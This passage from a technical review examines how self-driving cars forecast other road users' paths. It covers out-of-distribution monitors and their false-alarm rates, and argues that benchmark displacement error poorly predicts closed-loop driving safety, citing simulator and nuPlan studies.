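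At ten observed positions per second, the network's average error was 3.11 metres, compared with 4.40 for constant velocity. At one per second, the errors were 3.75 and 5.09 metres. The network's error was 21 to 30 percent lower at every rate, on both straight drives and turns, although the researchers had expected constant velocity to nearly catch up on straight drives when observations were sparse. A likely reason for the gap on straight drives is that "straight" describes only direction. A car braking for a junction counts as driving straight, but the constant-velocity model predicts that it will keep its last speed for six seconds. Gadzhiev and Morochko suggest this explanation but didn't test it.

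The constant-velocity predictor was more accurate for pedestrians. The network's error was 8 percent higher at ten positions per second and 24 percent higher at one. This may be due more to the network's training, which was dominated by vehicles, than to how pedestrians move. For cyclists and motorcyclists, neither predictor was clearly better.

Even a simple rule can go badly wrong if engineers choose the wrong version. A constant-acceleration model had an average error of 10.24 metres at ten positions per second, more than twice that of constant velocity. It estimates acceleration from three successive positions, dividing by the square of the time between them:

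$$a = \frac{p_t - 2p_{t-1} + p_{t-2}}{\Delta t^2}.$$

With readings 0.1 seconds apart, a 1-centimetre error in the latest position changes the estimated acceleration by 1 m/s², which moves a six-second forecast by about 18 metres. With readings a second apart, the same error moves it by 18 centimetres. The constant-velocity predictor's error for vehicles rose from 4.65 metres to 8.35 when the researchers used the average velocity over the whole five-second history instead of the latest velocity.

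Gadzhiev and Morochko point out that their results don't show which model a car should use before a manoeuvre, because they sorted the drives by what happened afterwards. The crash records show why the choice is hard. A constant-velocity model would have predicted that the woman in Tempe would keep crossing and that the speeding vehicle in San Francisco would go straight on. But it would have predicted that the car creeping out of a driveway near the Zoox robotaxi would continue into the lane, the mistake Zoox reported.

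### Forecasting the past

A monitor can try to recognise an unfamiliar scene without comparing two forecasts. The obvious measure is the error of the learned forecast, but the car doesn't know that error until the road user has moved. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, get round this by making the network forecast something that has already happened:

1. The software splits the observed track into an earlier and a later half.
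2. It stretches the earlier half to the length the predictor expects and passes it, with the scene, through the predictor's frozen encoder.
3. A new decoder, trained for this purpose, forecasts the later half.
4. The software compares this forecast with the later half, which it already has, and computes a loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{past}}$.
5. It calculates the gradient of that loss, meaning how fast the loss would change if the numbers $h$ entering the decoder's last layer changed.

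The alarm score is the length of that gradient:

$$S = \big\lVert \nabla_{h}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{past}} \big\rVert_2 .$$

A high score means that a small change in the network's internal description of the scene would greatly change how well it fits the observed motion. The monitor leaves the original predictor unchanged, so it can't make that predictor's forecasts worse.

In De Vita and colleagues' tests, the loss detected unfamiliar scenes no better than chance, while its gradient did much better. A toy case illustrates one reason, though it may not be the whole explanation. Suppose the decoder predicts one position with uncertainty $\sigma$ and is wrong by $e$ metres. Leaving out a constant, the loss is $e^2/2\sigma^2 + \ln \sigma$, and its gradient with respect to the predicted position has size $e/\sigma^2$. A vague forecast with $\sigma = 1$ and an error of 1 metre has a loss of 0.5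 and a gradient of 1. A confident forecast with $\sigma = 0.5$ and an error of 0.77 metres has the same loss, but its gradient is about 3.1. The gradient can therefore distinguish a confident mistake from a vague one with the same loss.

### New cities and missing turns

The main test used the vehicle data from *Shifts* (2021), which contains 600,000 ten-second scenes recorded by Yandex's self-driving cars in six places. Predictors train on scenes from Moscow in dry weather. The shifted evaluation scenes come from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, and some include rain or snow. Since one company's fleet recorded all the scenes, differences in recording format should matter less than when predictors train on one company's dataset and are tested on another's.

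The baseline predictors in *Shifts* had final errors 31 to 40 percent higher on the shifted scenes, but their uncertainty estimates hardly distinguished those scenes from familiar ones. *Shifts* suggests this may be because ordinary driving is already very uncertain. A network's uncertainty can be high at a Moscow junction simply because the driver could turn either way.

Researchers measure how well a method detects unfamiliar scenes with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose three familiar scenes score 1, 2 and 4, and two unfamiliar scenes score 3 and 5. The unfamiliar scene scores higher in five of the six possible pairings of a familiar scene with an unfamiliar one, so the AUROC is 83 percent. Random scores would give about 50 percent.

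On the *Shifts* data, the baselines' uncertainty scores had an AUROC of 51 to 53 percent. A later method that modelled the network's internal descriptions of familiar scenes reached 56.8 percent, and the gradient score reached 71.0 percent. The gradient score is a clear improvement, but given one familiar and one unfamiliar scene, the familiar one would still get the higher score in 29 of every 100 pairs. The test also counts every scene from Tel Aviv as unfamiliar, including a car driving steadily down a straight road, which the predictor may forecast well. This labelling partly explains the low AUROCs, and it means that even a high AUROC wouldn't show that the monitor finds bad forecasts.

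A second test, on the first Argoverse dataset, is closer to the problem of unexpected behaviour. De Vita and colleagues removed right turns, left turns or fast drives from the training data, then checked whether the monitor could pick them out:

| Withheld from training | Best older method | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|
| Right turns | 61.0% | 71.3% |
| Left turns | 55.2% | 70.3% |
| Fast drives | 70.8% | 79.2% |

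On the *Shifts* data, unfamiliar scenes had larger gradients, as the method assumes, but on Argoverse they often had smaller ones. The reported figures therefore probably treat a low score as the alarm. If so, treating a high score as the alarm, as on *Shifts*, would give an AUROC of about 30 percent for turns, which is worse than chance. De Vita and colleagues attribute the reversal to unstable training after they removed so many drives. A company wouldn't know whether a high or a low score should raise the alarm for a manoeuvre it has never recorded.

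The researchers also appear to have identified turns from the whole track, including the future part. Some of the detected turns may therefore have already been under way when the monitor computed its score, and the results don't separate these from turns that hadn't started.

### A warning one second before a crash

De Vita and colleagues also ran their monitor in a highway simulator, where a separately trained driving policy had to merge, cross an intersection or use a roundabout. They trained the monitor on 10,000 drives without a collision, then tested it on 1,000 safe drives and 1,000 that ended in a crash, using the monitor's score one second before impact. Its AUROC was 99.9 percent for merging, 96.1 for the intersection and 95.8 for the roundabout. Merging was an easy test, since two simple autoencoders scored just as well, but at the intersection the autoencoders reached only about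 65 percent.

This shows that the score can rise before a crash. But the monitor was meant to detect failures of a driving policy, not wrong forecasts of other people's movements. Half of the test drives ended in a crash, and the researchers report no false-alarm rate for a fixed threshold. The simulated car also did not respond to the warnings.

One second also leaves very little time to brake. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres in a second and needs 13.8 metres to stop when decelerating at 7 m/s², so it could just avoid a stationary obstacle if it braked fully the instant the alarm sounded. The simulator updated five times a second, so if the system waited for one more reading to confirm the alarm, the car would travel another 2.8 metres and could no longer avoid the collision by braking alone. Computing the score takes only 3 to 4 milliseconds, so almost all of the delay would come from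 waiting for evidence and from the brakes.

### False alarms

A detector with a good AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms, because unfamiliar scenes are rare. In *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, Guo and Su (2026) tested a monitor with an AUROC of 84 to 93 percent across datasets. When they set it to catch 95 percent of distribution shifts, it also raised an alarm in 24 to 39 percent of familiar cases.

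If one scene in 100 were unfamiliar, a monitor with the middle false-alarm rate, 31 percent on nuScenes, would correctly flag 95 of the 100 unfamiliar scenes in every 10,000, but it would also flag about 3,070 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Only 3 percent of its alarms would be right. If the car braked hard at every alarm, it would cause far more trouble than it prevented, including rear-end collisions like those of Cruise and Zoox. If it only left a slightly larger gap, the false alarms might be tolerable.

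Guo and Su's monitor uses the predictor's actual errors, which it learns as road users move. It adds up the evidence over time, so that one large error doesn't set off the alarm but a run of them does:

$$W_k = \max\big(0,\; W_{k-1} + D_k - \zeta\big).$$

$D_k$ measures how much the latest errors differ from those on familiar data, and $\zeta$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm sounds when $W$ passes a threshold. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. In tests, the average delay was about 17 to 21 time steps, or roughly two seconds at ten steps per second. The researchers created the unfamiliar scenes by shifting recorded tracks by about half a metre on average, so it isn't known how long the monitor would take to react to a real driver breaking the rules.

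A single threshold also doesn't suit every road. In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2025) found that prediction errors fall into a low group and a high group. The high group made up 6 percent of errors for one predictor on a highway dataset and 42 percent for another in dense city traffic. A threshold low enough for the highway would set off constant alarms in the city, so they adjust the threshold according to which group the latest error probably belongs to.

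Another way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alarm only when a wrong forecast would make the ego vehicle's plan worse, as Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022) do in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*. A badly predicted car on a side street behind the ego vehicle wouldn't trigger an alarm, however unusual its movement.

### Turns that haven't begun

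None of these monitors can detect an unusual manoeuvre if the motion before it looks ordinary. Before a driver turns left from a straight-on lane, the later half of the track follows naturally from the earlier half, so the gradient score gives no warning. The predictor's recent errors are also small, because the driver has so far moved as predicted. A monitor might still raise an alarm for another reason, such as an odd road layout.

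There is also little evidence of the turn when it begins. With Argoverse's two seconds of history, the gradient method compares its forecast with the last ten positions. Two tenths of a second into the turn, only two of those ten show any sign of it. A monitor based on the predictor's errors can't detect the turn until the driver has moved away from the forecast, and it takes longer still if it needs several errors in a row. By then, an ordinary predictor that reruns on the latest track may have started to predict the turn anyway, so the alarm is useful here only if it comes before that.

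An alarm has more time to work when an unfamiliar situation lasts longer. The pickup in Phoenix was travelling backwards and at an angle well before the first Waymo car reached it, and a flooded road or a new city stays unfamiliar for minutes or hours.

### What the planner can do with an alarm

An alarm doesn't predict where the other driver will go, so the most useful responses don't depend on knowing that. The car can slow down, leave more room or put off a turn across traffic. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h cuts the braking distance from about 14 metres to 5, assuming a deceleration of 7 m/s². *Shifts* also suggests that a car could ask a remote operator for help, though this takes too long if the other driver is already turning.

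Switching to a simpler predictor is riskier, because the car then acts on a different forecast that may also be wrong. *TPK* (2025) notes that SafetyNet, which replaces physically impossible forecasts with rule-based ones, loses accuracy when it does so. The effect also depends on the planner. *Closing the Loop* (2025) found in simulations that simple motion rules gave one planner its best results and another its worst.

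*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving system that brakes conservatively as a last resort, when none of its candidate paths passes a safety check. The braking doesn't have to pass that check, so there is less assurance that it's safe than there is for an approved path. Stopping can be dangerous, as when a Cruise car in San Francisco stopped partway through a turn and an oncoming vehicle hit it.

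*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives some evidence that responding to a fault can be a bigger problem than detecting it. Its monitor checks for faults that would prevent a simulated car from completing its route, which is a broader task than checking forecasts. In all 30 remaining failures that the paper analyses, the monitor had already triggered the fallback, but the fallback wasn't enough for the car to recover.

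## Whether smaller forecast errors make driving safer

A more accurate forecast makes driving safer only if it changes what the car does. Most of the tests described so far measure only the distance between a predicted path and the recorded one, not the effect on the car's actions. That distance also omits the direction of an error, which can determine whether the error matters.

### Two errors of 2 metres

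In a hypothetical case, a self-driving car and an oncoming car, each 1.8 metres wide, approach each other on a two-lane road with lanes 3.5 metres wide. The predictor forecasts that the oncoming car will stay in the middle of its lane. If both cars stay centred, they pass 1.7 metres apart.

| What the oncoming car does | Final error | Gap as the cars pass |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane, as forecast | 0 m | 1.7 m |
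| Stays in its lane, but 2 m further along than forecast | 2 m | 1.7 m |
| Drifts 2 m towards the ego vehicle's path | 2 m | None (they overlap by 0.3 m) |

Suppose a forecast misplaces an oncoming car by 2 metres. If the error is along the lane, a car travelling at 50 km/h arrives 0.14 seconds early, which makes no difference to a self-driving car going straight on. A sideways error of the same size can cause a head-on crash. Both errors count as 2 metres in minFDE, and neither is a miss at the usual threshold.

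The 0.14-second error along the lane might matter if the ego vehicle were turning left through a tight gap in front of the oncoming car. The predictor could also make the opposite sideways error and forecast a drift that never happens. That error would also be 2 metres, but it would probably cause unnecessary braking, as in some of the robotaxi recalls.

### Eight predictors in a driving simulator

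In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether predictors with smaller errors on a fixed dataset also produce better driving. They chose ten predictors, from constant velocity to large neural networks. Two were too slow to run while the car was driving, which left eight, including HiVT, on which DESTINE's encoder is based.

The simulator, SUMMIT, fills real-world maps with cars, cyclists and pedestrians who react to one another and sometimes break the rules. The self-driving car followed a 50-metre route, and the planner controlled only its speed. Tran and colleagues ran each predictor in 50 scenarios per experiment, with two planners. RVO, a simple planner, treats the forecast as certain and looks only a short way ahead. DESPOT accounts for uncertainty and for how other road users respond to the car.

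The driving score is the average of three measures: how often the car came within 1 metre of someone, its speed, and how smoothly it drove. Tran and colleagues counted near passes because DESPOT rarely caused collisions. Only the first measure is about safety, so a predictor could improve the score by making the car drive faster, even if the car also passed close to people more often.

The researchers found no significant correlation between the predictors' average error on recordings from the simulator and the driving score with either planner. With DESPOT, driving scores tended to be higher with predictors that had larger errors, though this may have been chance. Measuring error on only the best of six predicted paths didn't produce a reliable link either. Unfamiliar data can't explain these results, because the researchers trained the predictors on recordings from the same simulator.

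### The dynamics gap

Tran and colleagues attribute most of the mismatch to what they call the dynamics gap. In traffic, the forecast affects how the ego vehicle moves, and other people respond to that movement, but in a recording the ego vehicle moves the same way whichever predictor is being tested.

Suppose the ego vehicle wants to merge in front of another car. If its predictor forecasts that the other driver will give way, the ego vehicle moves over and the driver brakes. If the predictor forecasts that the driver won't give way, the ego vehicle waits and the driver goes past. Each forecast helps make itself true, but a recording contains only one of the two outcomes, so scoring against it would mark the other forecast as wrong.

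In symbols, if $s_t$ is the state of the scene and $a_t$ the forecast, then

$$s^{\text{ego}}_{t+1} = T_1(s_t, a_t), \qquad s^{\text{others}}_{t+1} = T_2(s_t).$$

In a recording, $T_1$ returns the next recorded position regardless of the planner's action $a_t$. In a simulator with a working planner, $a_t$ changes the ego vehicle's position, which is part of the next state and so affects other road users one step later.

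The researchers then measured each predictor's error during the simulated drives. This error tracked the driving score much more closely. They report that the dynamics gap accounts for 77.0 percent of the mismatch when the car plans with RVO and 70.3 percent when it plans with DESPOT.

These percentages appear to measure how much of the distance to a perfect correlation of −1 disappears when the error is measured on the drives instead of the recordings. If so, the correlation went from about 0 to −0.77 with RVO, and from about +0.65 to −0.51 with DESPOT. With eight predictors, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.71 to be statistically significant, so the DESPOT result could be due to chance. Tran and colleagues call both correlations strong, but later describe the DESPOT one as unsatisfactory.

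By the same method, switching from one predicted path to several accounts for 70 percent of the mismatch with RVO. This and the earlier figure add up to well over 100 percent, so the percentages also aren't shares of a whole.

It is also uncertain whether larger forecast errors cause worse driving or the reverse. A car that brakes erratically may provoke unusual reactions that are hard to forecast. The study is still good evidence that error measured on recordings is a poor guide to how a predictor will perform in a moving car. Its alternative, measuring error during driving, is much less convenient because a developer must first run the drives, and will then have the driving results anyway.

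### Accuracy and computing time

In the tests above, DESPOT could make a fixed number of forecasts however long they took. Tran and colleagues also ran it with a time limit. Each simulated step lasts 0.03 seconds, and they gave the planner either that long, ten times as long or about 30 times as long to compute. The table shows the driving scores, where higher is better:

| Predictor | Time per forecast | Real time | 10 times as long | 30 times as long |
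|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbour | 224 ms | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

In real time, the fastest predictors led to the best driving. DESPOT calls the predictor repeatedly as it compares possible actions. In 0.03 seconds, it can get about 30 constant-velocity forecasts but only one from HiVT. When HiVT was given 30 times as long, its score came within 0.01 of constant velocity's, so it did worse in real time mostly because it runs slowly.

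RVO makes only one forecast per step, so a slow predictor reduces its performance much less. The penalty in the table therefore depends on the planner and the hardware. Still, a 2-centimetre gain on a benchmark, like DESTINE's over HiVT, could be outweighed by the delay if the calculation takes a third longer.

### The same forecasts with a better planner

*Closing the Loop* uses real recordings instead of simulated traffic, and its results support the view that benchmark accuracy is a weak guide to driving performance. It tests several predictors with two planners on 50 interactive scenes, such as merges and pedestrian crossings, from the nuPlan dataset. The simple planner uses only the most probable path for each road user. The contingency planner makes a separate plan for each of several possible futures, but all the plans start the same way so that it can choose between them later.

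| Predictor | Final error in these scenes, best of six | Collisions, simple planner | Collisions, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast | 0 m | 12% | 2% |
| Wayformer | 1.95 m | 14% | 6% |
| MTR | 2.20 m | 12% | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 2.31 m | 16% | 2% |
| AutoBot | 2.47 m | 14% | 8% |

The simple planner had collisions in six of the 50 scenes even with a perfect forecast, so a better predictor alone could not have prevented them. Changing the planner cut the number to one. MTR-Mini, which has 86 percent fewer weights than MTR, also had one collision with the contingency planner, compared with four for full-size MTR. A difference of three scenes is too small to show that the smaller model is safer, but the results don't suggest that the larger model's accuracy helped.

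Very inaccurate forecasts did affect driving. With the contingency planner, simple motion rules received the lowest overall driving score, although they caused only two collisions. With the simple planner, they matched the best learned predictors on the overall score but had the most collisions, nine in 50 scenes, so a good overall score does not rule out a safety problem.

The two studies differ on whether driving suffers when a predictor's forecasts keep changing from moment to moment. Tran and colleagues found little connection between these changes and driving performance. But in the nuPlan scenes, AutoBot's forecasts changed the most, and its driving score was the worst with the simple planner, which had to keep changing its plan. AutoBot's probabilities were also poor, so it isn't clear which fault caused the low score.

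The nuPlan test is only partly closed-loop. The ego vehicle acts on its forecasts, but the other road users follow their recorded tracks whatever the ego vehicle does. This makes the predictors easier to compare, but it also removes the reactions that cause the dynamics gap. The practice is still common. For example, *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) describes its test as closed-loop, although the surrounding road users replay recorded paths.

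### Displacement in the car's own plan

Researchers also use displacement error to compare a self-driving vehicle's planned path with the one a human driver took. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (June 2026), Sun, Zheng and colleagues asked whether that error shows how safe the plan is. They didn't score forecasts of other road users, so their results are about displacement error as a measure rather than about any predictor.

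They used 151 difficult scenes from a Waymo dataset. For each scene, annotators compared the planned path with the human driver's path and judged whether the difference introduced a new threat. The threats fall into 32 categories based on California's driver handbook, from collision risks to poor-quality driving. The main measure is the share of scenes in which the plan adds no threat:

| Planner | Average error over 5 s | No added threat | No added collision threat |
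|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 35% | 83% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 47% | 84% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 49% | 91% |

Poutine stayed closest to the human driver's path but added threats most often, while RAP strayed furthest and added them least often. The ranking is the same for collision threats alone, which are more serious than the poor-quality driving that makes up many of the other threats. As Sun and colleagues show, this happens because a small departure in the wrong direction can create a severe collision risk, while another of similar size can be a safe alternative.

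Within one planner's results, larger displacement errors tended to go with more threats, especially over longer periods. This relationship did not hold when Sun and colleagues compared planners, which is how benchmarks normally use displacement error.

The reversed ranking is weak evidence of a general rule because it covers only three planners, and the gap between VMA and RAP amounts to about three scenes. The judgements also depend on the annotators' training: three researchers from the project agreed fairly well, but two outside annotators were less consistent. The team also removed scenes with obvious uncertainty about what would happen next, which are the scenes where forecasts of other people's behaviour matter most.

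Other measures taken from recordings may predict driving performance better than displacement error does. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published scores for planners on two benchmarks. Multiplying the scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable road and making progress ranked eight planners in nearly the same order as a simulator did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Earlier work had found no reliable correlation for average or final displacement error. Eight planners is again a small sample, and the study concerns the car's own plan rather than its forecasts of other road users.

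### CARNOVEL: driving on unfamiliar roads

Several years before these studies, Filos, Tigas and colleagues made simulated cars drive on kinds of road left out of training, which none of the later studies did. They used a benchmark called CARNOVEL, described in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020). They trained driving networks on one town in the CARLA simulator, using drives by its built-in autopilot, then tested the networks on roundabouts, hills, turns that weren't right angles, and busier streets.

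Their method, robust imitative planning (RIP), trains several copies of a network. Each copy $k$ estimates the likelihood $q_k(y \mid x)$ that the expert would drive path $y$ in scene $x$. RIP chooses the path whose lowest rating is highest, while also heading for a given destination $G$:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y}\; \Big[\min_k\, \log q_k(y \mid x) + \log p(G \mid y)\Big].$$

Suppose three copies assign likelihoods of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.01 to a swerve, and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 to slowing down. If both paths suit the destination equally well, RIP slows down, because one copy rates the swerve as very unlike expert driving. A second version of RIP averages the logarithms of the likelihoods instead.

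The table shows the share of drives that reached the destination without an infraction:

| Unfamiliar scene | Single network | RIP, worst rating | RIP, average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 74% | 87% | 84% |
| Hills | 70% | 88% | 98% |
| Busy town | 47% | 63% | 65% |
| Roundabouts | 20% | 42% | 38% |

RIP improved on the single network everywhere, but still failed on more than half of the roundabout drives. A version that used the highest rating from the same kind of ensemble succeeded on only 6 percent of the roundabout drives. The benefit therefore came from using the copies' disagreement cautiously, not just from having several copies.

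Filos and colleagues also found that disagreement between the copies, measured four seconds before 50 crashes, was a useful warning sign, while the single network's own likelihood was not. A four-second warning would be much more useful than the one-second warning in De Vita and colleagues' tests, but Filos and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate.

In a further version, AdaRIP, the car hands control to an expert when its networks disagree by more than a threshold, then updates them with the expert's demonstration. Success on the hardest scenes rose with the number of demonstrations, although the researchers show this only in a graph. The expert was CARLA's autopilot, which can take over at once, unlike a distracted person. Filos and colleagues also acknowledge that the method needs many examples and is prone to losing old skills.

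### Closed-loop tests of goals

An appendix to the CARNOVEL study compares fixed and free candidate paths in closed loop. Filos and colleagues had RIP choose from 64 paths clustered from the training drives, much as MTR uses 64 clustered endpoints. This was 20 times faster and did no harm in familiar scenes, but they report, without figures, that the fixed set was "not useful" in unfamiliar ones. The result fits the worry about destinations fixed in training, though it concerns where the ego vehicle should go.

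*Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Francis, Chen and colleagues, 2022) generates goals from the scene. Its network turns the camera view and the planned route into a distribution of possible positions for the ego vehicle a short time ahead. A planner then finds a drivable path to each sampled goal. On CARNOVEL, the method completed more drives than RIP's worst-rating version on roundabouts (80 percent compared with 42 percent) and in busy towns (76 percent compared with 63 percent). It did slightly worse on unusual turns (83 percent compared with 87 percent).

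The roundabout result is the most encouraging closed-loop evidence here for goals computed from the scene. But Francis and colleagues also changed the perception network, added a model of how the car moves and tied its goals to the shape of the road, and they don't report a version that changes only the goals. In the busy town, their car also committed more infractions per kilometre than RIP. Most importantly, the goals are for the ego vehicle, whose route is already known. Inferring that another driver is about to turn from the wrong lane is a different and harder task.

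*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (Yadav and Meisen, 2026) doesn't test goal inference either. Yadav and Meisen train a network to predict the ego vehicle's path by letting it drive among simulated road users and learn to correct its own errors. This cut collisions by up to 27.0 percent on nuScenes and up to 79.5 percent at busy junctions in another dataset. However, they take the simulated road users' goals from the recordings, so the software never has to infer them. In the final tests, all other road users follow recorded paths.

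Among tests of estimating other road users' goals, the IGP2 simulations come closest to showing whether smaller forecast errors make driving safer. They show the value of keeping less likely goals in the plan, but not whether revising beliefs about goals works better than a learned predictor with fixed goals. Karim and colleagues tested DESTINE only on recordings.

### What a claim about safety would need

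To show that better goal estimation makes driving safer, researchers would have to test the old and new predictors in the same simulated car, changing only how they estimate goals. Other road users in the simulation would have to respond to the car, and computing time would have to count as part of the car's reaction time. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with at least two planners, since a planner may mask an improvement or fail to use it. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends combining this kind of test with one on real recordings, because simulated traffic has its own faults.

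The results should list collisions, near misses and unnecessary hard braking separately from speed and comfort. They should also separate familiar scenes from those withheld from training, including scenes where drivers ignore their lane. Otherwise, an improvement in ordinary traffic could hide a decline in the cases that goal estimation is supposed to help with.

Such a test would need far more than 50 scenes. By the usual formula, researchers would need about 1,100 independent scenes for each predictor to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the collision rate from 4 percent to 2 percent. Running both predictors on the same scenes might reduce that number. But recordings contain few illegal turns, so researchers would have to simulate most of the drivers who make them. The result would then depend on whether the simulated drivers slow, drift and react as real drivers do.
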